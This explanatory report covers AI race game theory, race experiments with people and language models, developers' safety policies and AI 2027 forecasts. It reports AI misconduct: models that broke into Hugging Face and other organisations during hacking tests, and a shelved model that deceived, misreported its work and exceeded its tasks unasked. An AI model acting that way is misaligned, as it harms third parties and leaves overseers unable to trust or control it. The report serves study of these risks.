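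- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety makes no difference.
- A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, running from 0 to 1. So 1 − *e* is the same thing as *w* in the earlier example.

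When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, because the differences in capability between teams are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. When *μ* is low, a less capable team can easily overtake a better one by skimping on safety.

The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

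*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. A third team would raise the risk to two thirds.

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and finally everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

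| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity has the clearest effect, since lowering it never increases the risk, whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

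Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or has a close rival has less reason to cut corners on safety. Weak teams cut corners when they know their own capability, and if teams know everyone's, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. But learning about each other can also lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, it falls from 56% to 42% when teams that knew only their own capability learn each other's.

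In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead with full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Doubling its lead would double its safety level, and so would halving its enmity. Anthropic and others hope a larger American lead would increase safety in this way.

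The finding about information depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. A team may learn how strong its rivals are, but it never sees what they do, so it can't respond. It also can't choose not to build. Newer models relax both restrictions.

### Would self-interest lead to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, and pausing carries none. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, so a *C* of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

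If one country pauses, the other should pause too when

*C* > (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^−*B*) × *L* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *L* is a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing alone improves a country's odds, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a country should pause even if the other keeps racing.

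For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, at the paper's lower level of uncertainty, the boundaries are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both countries race below 1.6, they are in a stag hunt between the boundaries, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. On the scale of the Careful-or-Fast example, the boundaries equal *w* values of about 0.61 and 0.90. These are higher than the 0.23 and 0.66 in that example, mainly because a lone racer runs a smaller risk in this model.

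Countries behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should then pause if *C* is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the follower should join the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. Between those values, a responsible leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, which American officials fear from China, "Subversion".

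In AI 2027, by contrast, China is behind and asks for a treaty, and the United States refuses. The difference comes from what a pause means. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence, and the leader probably still wins, but safely, so the follower gains little from a pause. In a real moratorium nobody would win, so a country that expected to lose the race could gain a lot from one. The paper's "moratorium" is closer to perfectly safe development, so the model probably understates how willing a follower would be to stop.

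The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a pause is completely safe. If pausing left a 5% risk and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the lower boundary for evenly matched countries would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. It cites the open letters and polls of 2023, the Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. That evidence is mostly about experts and the public, but the *C* that matters is a few leaders' estimate of that harm. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as recently as September 2026. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a moratorium.

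### Watching the rival

Models in which rivals choose only once leave out what they learn about each other along the way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each develop at full speed until they stop, and can never restart. Developing further raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company whose rival has stopped should continue as long as further work raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. A month of work that adds 3% to all future profits is worth doing at a 2% risk of disaster but not at a 4% risk. If each company can instantly see the other stop, both stop by the time the risk equals the gain, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. Competition can still push them further than a monopolist would go.

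A company that stops racing falls behind until its rival notices, and it remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating. If companies are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If they learn sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two sensible companies almost certainly stop. Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. Both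 may then keep going when they would otherwise have stopped at once. Even faster detection removes this problem.

These results depend on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that all the danger comes from development. Under these assumptions, once both companies stop, they are safe and keep earning money. A real company can restart in secret, and its existing models may also be dangerous.

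In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can change speed, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies are in danger whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research. They can either race or pace, which means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with two cutoffs:

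(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. In one example in the paper, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, companies that start level with safety cannot stay at a slow pace permanently. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or stay at the slow pace. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

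So companies cooperate more easily when the technology is more dangerous. A yearly risk too low to make them slow down can still make disaster likely over time. At 5% a year, the chance of disaster over 20 years is 64%. Faster safety research also makes companies more willing to slow down, because they give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

The second paper also looks at models that companies use internally before anyone outside knows about them. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds. When danger is between the two cutoffs, pacing may still work if the rival's response is delayed briefly, but not if the delay is long. With the same profit figures, raising a constant danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay at which pacing still works about seven times as long.

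Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. This would work only if rivals heard what the evaluators found. An evaluator who reports only to the host company may make that company safer but would not reassure its rivals.

This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse, because the effect depends on what a company knows. If it learns that a rival is close behind and it will have no chance to respond later, it has a reason to cut corners. But if it can see whether the rival has sped up, it can hold back on the condition that the rival does too. An agreement therefore benefits more from companies knowing what their rivals are doing than from knowing who is ahead.

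The September paper's results depend on companies believing that a disaster would end their own profits. An executive who doubts this will behave as though the danger were below the first cutoff, even if it is above the second. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whether or not the companies pay for it.

### Why companies go faster than they would together

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons competing companies go too fast. In his main case, three companies have AI that is somewhere between automating machine learning engineering and surpassing human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable.

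| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

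The rule in the fourth row would maximize the companies' combined profits, not counting anyone else's losses. Under it, the companies nearly stop capability research. The period still ends, because compute doubles every six months and even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. A racing company demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, a measure of danger added up over time. He divides this into three parts:

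- 0.25 points come from impatience, since later profits are worth less. This part would remain if the companies acted together.
- 0.50 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other two thirds fall on its rivals.
- 7.5 points come from the contest. A company that arrives early is more likely to win the market.

Removing the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. But this overstates the contest's importance, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is also more willing to take risks for the prize. If Gan first makes companies count all the danger they create, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

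If one company adopts the common rule alone, its two rivals cut their share of compute for capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Putting more compute into safety also reduces risk less than it seems to, because companies respond by racing harder. When each puts 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe if they race falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the safety accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which leaves every company free to choose its speed.

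Gan's most unexpected result is that if all companies immediately published every discovery about capability, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under the common rule. This supports AI 2040's demand that developers publish their research. In practice, however, companies publish late and leave things out, and Gan's model does not include the foreign rivals who would also read the research.

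The breakdown depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their compute into capability research. He calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so, rather than measuring its strength. He also took the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project. So if companies would race at that speed when the danger was that high, impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain why they do.

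### What someone would have to measure

None of these models can settle whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Several of these numbers could at least be estimated.

The most important factor is how bad each government thinks losing would be. One could ask officials, perhaps during a crisis exercise, to imagine that their rival is certain to win safely, and then ask how large a risk of disaster they would accept to win instead. An official who would accept up to 30% has a *w* of 0.7. The Careful-or-Fast example is a prisoner's dilemma only if an official would accept a 77% chance of disaster to avoid losing. Few people would admit to that, though some might if losing meant the end of their government.

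But the answer also depends on how dangerous they think racing is. If an official believes the risks are a tenth as large (1%, 4% and 5%), the game is a prisoner's dilemma for any *w* below about 0.92. Two governments that feel the same about losing could still be playing different games because their scientists disagree about the risks. Persuading a sceptical government that the danger is real may therefore do more to bring about an agreement than improving relations with its rival.

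Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety. In the example, the dilemma disappears at every *w* from 0 to 1 if a developer that cuts safety alone wins less than 75% of the time. That chance depends on how long safety work takes compared with the lead. An American company's lead over its American rivals is much shorter than its lead over Chinese ones, so it could be in a prisoner's dilemma with an American rival and in a stag hunt with a Chinese one.

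The type of game also depends on how much danger a single reckless developer adds. If one fast rival raised the risk to 30% instead of 40%, the example would no longer include a stag hunt, only a prisoner's dilemma for *w* below about 0.47. Cheating would be more attractive because a lone cheat would run less risk. Evidence on whether one misaligned AI could cause a disaster by itself, or whether other developers' systems could contain it, would help estimate this danger.

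How long it takes to notice a rival's move is central to both papers by Fudenberg and Koh. For companies, one measure of this delay is how many months they use a model internally before releasing it, which they could already report. For governments, the equivalent is how long a large secret training run could go unnoticed.

Finally, someone would have to find out how much a month of delay helps safety research. In Gan's main case, if safety researchers learn nothing during the delay, slowing down only prolongs the danger, and even companies acting together would not slow down. One test would be to give researchers a deliberately misaligned model and a fixed deadline, then repeat the exercise with six more months. If the extra time didn't help them find and fix the problem, the case for a slowdown would be much weaker.

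## Evidence that competition changes how developers behave

The models of Armstrong, Gan and others show when a competitor would benefit from cutting safety, but not whether people and companies do so in practice. In 2026 two research teams published experiments in which players competed in a simple AI race. The leading AI companies also made several decisions that year that outsiders can compare with the theory.

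### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round it had a 20% chance of ending. Players also earned points in each round:

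| Player's choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who got furthest won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

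Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, and these people didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more than the other two. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own statistics.)

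The rules of the game may explain why 60% and 90% made no difference. Take a nine-round race with a maximum of 90%, against an opponent who always plays Safe. A player who also stays Safe ties and earns 50 + 9 = 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect

0.9 × (100 + 8 + 2.4) ≈ 99 points.

At a maximum of 60%, the same tactic is worth about 103. Both groups therefore had nearly the same incentive to edge ahead, and the maximum applied only to players who were reckless throughout.

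The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. In the clearest pattern, players who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. A second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, lowers this to about 1.3 times, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect reckless players being paired together.

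The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), which differs only in leaving out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern is reversed, with slightly more Unsafe play among those further ahead. Players often get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits.

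### What the game can show about companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much more reckless a rival makes players. Measuring that would require a comparison group that played alone or against someone too far behind to matter. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which makes it more like a product recall than the shared disaster in most models of an AI race.

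The players were also unlike companies. They had two minutes for each decision and could earn at most £5 in bonuses, and 44% of those analysed were from South Africa. At a company, engineers, lawyers and directors have weeks to argue about whether to release a model, and they know that customers and regulators will judge the result. Some of them will be more cautious than someone playing for £2, but they also have far more to gain by winning.

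The experiment gives some support to one assumption behind the stag hunt, that people's caution depends partly on what they see the other side do. It can't show how strongly a chief executive would react. The Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the debate, funded Han, though the paper openly reports its failed predictions.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger team that included both researchers published a study of language models playing the same game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people from the first experiment. The models differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds:

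| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, another Gemini, falls between the last two. People averaged near the middle, but individuals ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe. Pham and colleagues used a program to group races with similar moves, and it found eleven patterns. People's races included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's included two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe.

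The method explains part of this contrast. Sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than sixty people playing once each. The models also played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model usually faced a cautious opponent and had little reason to play less cautiously.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on a smaller model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. A model that rarely chooses Unsafe might be weighing the risk or just reacting to the word "unsafe".

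In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. Falling behind had a clearer effect on it than on people, although not all other models behaved this way. If companies start letting AI agents advise on when to release a model, the choice of agent could matter as much as pressure from rivals.

### Rules that loosen when a rival goes ahead

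Companies have also put their response to rivals in writing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. The framework allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, to avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety".

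The clause is reasonable in that a refusal from ChatGPT protects fewer people if anyone can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had barely changed, it could go down to 41 and still be more careful than the rival. A third company with the same rule could then do the same.

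Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, but a year later OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and its August 2026 account of new safety measures describes only stricter requirements. The clause therefore shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals, but not whether it has ever given in to that pressure.

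Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor, its old policy was to stop training at a certain level of ability unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in the third version of the policy. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

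Anthropic's decision to give up its promise is the most direct evidence that competition changes a developer's behaviour, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. It acted because it expected that if one developer paused to work on safety, others would go ahead with weak protections and set the pace. But the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

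The July version replaces the old promise with several that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
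| Every competitor at or near this level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic promises the least in the last row, which describes the race that most people worry about. In the first row, it commits to using a lead to improve safety, which its essay on China did not do. But that commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it could hardly know that while OpenAI and Google keep their best systems private.

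Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, also began with a rather negative view, but points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The policy change affects what the company will do with future models.

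Neither company specifies in its document which rivals it has in mind. A Chinese developer could easily trigger OpenAI's clause, because DeepSeek and others publish weights that they cannot take back. Anthropic's reasons fit American rivals better. Anthropic believes Chinese models are at least several months behind, so they are not "blazing ahead". The regulation it complains is missing could also bind OpenAI and Google but not DeepSeek.

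### Less time for testing

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's framework from that month partly explains why. The company could now release better models more often, so it planned to rely on automated tests that could keep up with that pace, along with occasional, slower investigations by experts.

A shorter review can be as good as a longer one, since software can run tests in an hour that once took a team a week. But automated tests mostly find problems that someone has thought to look for. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because its teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of thorough ones.

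OpenAI's releases came even faster in 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Competition for customers who can switch to Claude or Gemini in an afternoon explains this schedule better than fear of China does, because a company with a lead of several months does not need a new model every few weeks. A wish to show investors growth would also explain it better.

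### The July 2026 break-in

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). TechSpot reports that the agents also attacked other organisations. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete tests of their hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

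That explanation doesn't involve a competitor. Competition might explain why OpenAI wasn't watching more closely, or why it didn't act on the earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered.

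With this safeguard, the same chips do about 17% less work. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a Safe player advanced a third less than an Unsafe one. This safeguard therefore slows a developer less, but a careful company needs several. A developer with close rivals has an obvious reason to avoid that loss, but a monopolist would also like to save a sixth of its computing budget, so the loss alone doesn't show that competition was to blame.

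OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which models earn rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It took these steps even though it had close American rivals.

Several other pressures pushed OpenAI in the same direction. TechSpot points out that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI had also found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its framework requires development to halt at that level until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under new controls and kept much of the rest paused. It launched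 GPT-6 Astra in September.

Awareness of rivals can also make a company more careful. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company that expects others to build models with equally dangerous hacking abilities has reason to strengthen its defences as well as to hurry.

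### Models the companies held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

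OpenAI did not release the model, which shows that competitive pressure does not always determine what a developer does. The timing makes this stronger evidence, because a conference is when a company most wants something new to show customers and investors.

However, the decision probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so OpenAI still had a new flagship. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, and a business that uses one for its accounts may not buy another. Commercial interest and public safety therefore both favored the decision. A harder test of whether a company will put safety ahead of sales would be a model that customers love but that could help someone build a weapon, or one that behaves perfectly for users and looks untrustworthy only in laboratory tests.

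In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to sell. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. In response, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

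Holding back a release does not clearly show restraint. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to write code and run experiments, which may be the fastest way to win a race. Holding back also hides the company's progress from rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is harder for everyone to stay slow when they take a long time to notice a rival's progress. In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain does most of its racing with models that the public never sees.

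A delay in training is more convincing, because it slows the company itself. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. The length of the postponement matters a great deal, since a week would be little more than routine practice.

The employees are more suspicious of investors than of China. Several told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, had listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks in its share prospectus. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their original price for the first time. But this was in trading before the market opened, and one morning's fall is too little evidence to tell whether shareholders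 dislike caution, dislike danger, or were reacting to something else.

### Which rival causes the pressure?

A company that refuses to pause for two weeks is probably worried about American rivals. The pause would use up a third of its lead over an American rival six weeks behind, but only about 6% of its lead over a Chinese rival eight months behind. OpenAI's two-week pause is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept a six-month one, during which China could catch up most of the way.

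The timing of cuts to testing would help show whether they result from domestic competition, Chinese competition or pressure from investors. Companies could publish how many days they spend testing each finished model and what they test in that time. If OpenAI's testing gets shorter after a launch by Google or Anthropic, but not after one by DeepSeek or Alibaba, the pressure is mainly domestic. If investors are the cause, testing should get shorter before funding rounds and quarterly results, even when no rival has launched anything. In that case, DeepMind should also test for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic under the same competition, because Google can fund it from its other profits.

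Companies' attitudes to common rules can also suggest which rivals they fear most. A company that mainly fears its American rivals should welcome a law that makes all of them test for two months, because none could use the time to get ahead, while a company that mainly fears China should oppose it. OpenAI has promised to develop shared standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and to back international rules on when development should slow or stop. This is consistent with worry about American rivals, though a promise to support rules is easy to make before anyone proposes a strict one.

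Internal records would be better evidence than public statements, since companies have good reason to mention China when they talk to US officials. Outside evaluators with access to internal memos about the decision to release a model could count how often executives mention a Chinese competitor, an American one or a revenue target. They could also look for safety work that the company dropped when no competitor was close, as OpenAI may have done with the alignment team it set up in 2023.

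Researchers could test the same question cheaply by changing the race game so that some players have no opponent, some have one far behind, and some have one level with them. Another group would have no opponent but would lose part of their pay after every slow round, to simulate pressure from an impatient investor. If that group chose Unsafe as often as the players with a close rival, an agreement between companies or countries would remove less of the pressure than its supporters hope.

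## How AI 2027 has compared with events

Competition matters most when a few months' lead decides who builds superintelligence first. AI 2027 predicted that this stage would arrive in 2027. Its estimates were later pushed back by two to four years, then brought forward in November 2026 to about the original date.

### How the authors made the forecast

The forecast estimates how long it will take for AI to automate coding, and how long from there to superintelligence. For the first estimate, its authors came to rely mostly on METR's time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. On the AXRP podcast, the host gave the latest figure as 14 hours, and Eli Lifland thought it had been about two hours a year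 earlier. That is nearly three doublings in a year, or about one every four months.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster must estimate how long a horizon an "automated coder" would need. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In December 2025 Lifland estimated 125 years of human work, and in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated one year.

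The forecaster also has to decide whether the doublings will speed up. Lifland thinks they will, because an AI needs to learn fewer new skills to get from 100-year projects to 500-year ones than from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones.

The table shows how much these choices matter. It starts from 14 hours and assumes that a working year is 2,000 hours and that the next doubling takes four months.

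| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 29 months | 21 months |
| 125 working years | 56 months | 31 months |

The same measurement can therefore put automated coding less than two years away or almost five. AI 2027's own model ties the horizon to training compute and better algorithms instead of calendar time, so progress slows if investment slows and speeds up once AI helps with research.

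Lifland told AXRP that the length of the second step, from automated coding to superintelligence, probably depends on when AI automates coding. If that happens soon, it will have taken less compute and fewer discoveries than people feared, and the same will probably be true of the remaining steps.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the single most likely year, though they were never confident in it. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The medians are later than the most likely year because forecasts like these have a long tail of later dates. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

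Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing. It had moved later by publication, but the team kept the 2027 date partly because "it would be annoying to change", as Astral Codex Ten admitted at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the difference to the scenario's introduction in November 2025.

That month Kokotajlo said his median was now around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers including the *Guardian* had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The complaint is fair, although the scenario's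 title did feature the most likely year.

### The criticism of the timelines model

The strongest technical criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger who writes as titotal. The original model gave a 45% weight to the possibility that doublings would speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, then all the doublings that follow, however many there are, fit into

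4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that could only manage 14-second tasks today would reach that point on the same day as one that could manage 14-hour tasks. The forecast in this half of the model therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on how capable AI is now. titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data badly, and that a graph the forecasters had posted online did not represent their model.

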